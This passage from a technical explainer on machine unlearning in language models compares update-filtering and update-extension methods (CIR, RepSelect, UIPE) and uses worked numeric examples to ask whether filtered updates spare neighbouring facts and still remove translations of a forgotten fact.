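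On TOFU, UIPE worked best with the smallest forget set. Combined with KL minimisation, it brought forget quality close to the perfect score of 1 with little loss of utility. With 10% of the authors in the forget set, it did not improve KL minimisation and improved three other methods only slightly. With plain gradient ascent, extending the update too far lowered forget quality.

To first order, extending an update multiplies all its effects by the same number. With α = 1, the effect on A in the example rises from 50 to 100 and the effect on B from 36 to 72, so the effect on B is still 72% of the effect on A. Filtering changes that percentage. Extension also increases the effect both on facts that reveal the target, such as John's insulin, and on facts that merely resemble it, such as another country's capital. Filtering has the opposite problem, because it may preserve the insulin fact along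 with the capitals.

### Neighbouring facts and translations

The papers on CIR and RepSelect do not test whether a filtered update spares individual neighbouring facts after unlearning. The measurement with Madrid and Rome comes closest but involves no unlearning. In the experiment on famous people, Sondej and colleagues recorded answers to 275 questions about ten other people. These answers could reveal collateral forgetting, but the paper does not report the results. Zhou and colleagues' scores for retained authors cover similar facts, but only as averages over thousands of questions.

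Filtering is also harder when the forget set contains a single fact than when it is large. If the set contains only the Paris fact and only one token matters, the mean activation is that token's activation, so CIR would remove all of it and leave no update. RepSelect would find only one direction and, because that direction is also the weakest, would leave the update unfiltered. Either method would have to use other facts, such as a retain set of capitals, to learn what is shared. The version of RepSelect that uses the retain set could do this.

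These papers also don't test whether a filtered update still removes translations of the fact. Lizzo and Heck's projection passed their tests in several languages, but it protected a related task rather than similar facts about other authors. The result probably depends on which directions a translation shares with the original. Suppose a French version of fact A has the same activation, (3, 1, 0, 0), because the model recognises France in both languages. Its output gradient is (2, 0, 0, 0) plus a part specific to French.

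| Filter | Effect on A | Effect on the French version | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 36 |
| First coordinate removed from activations only | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| First coordinate removed from both sides | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Filtering both sides would confine the forgetting to one language. Filtering only the activations would protect the Madrid fact and still remove 80% as much of the Paris fact in French as in English. If translations instead shared their output gradients and differed in their activations, filtering only the output gradients would be better. Researchers could test which case is closer to the truth by unlearning the Paris fact with each filter and then asking the model for the capitals of France and Spain in several languages.
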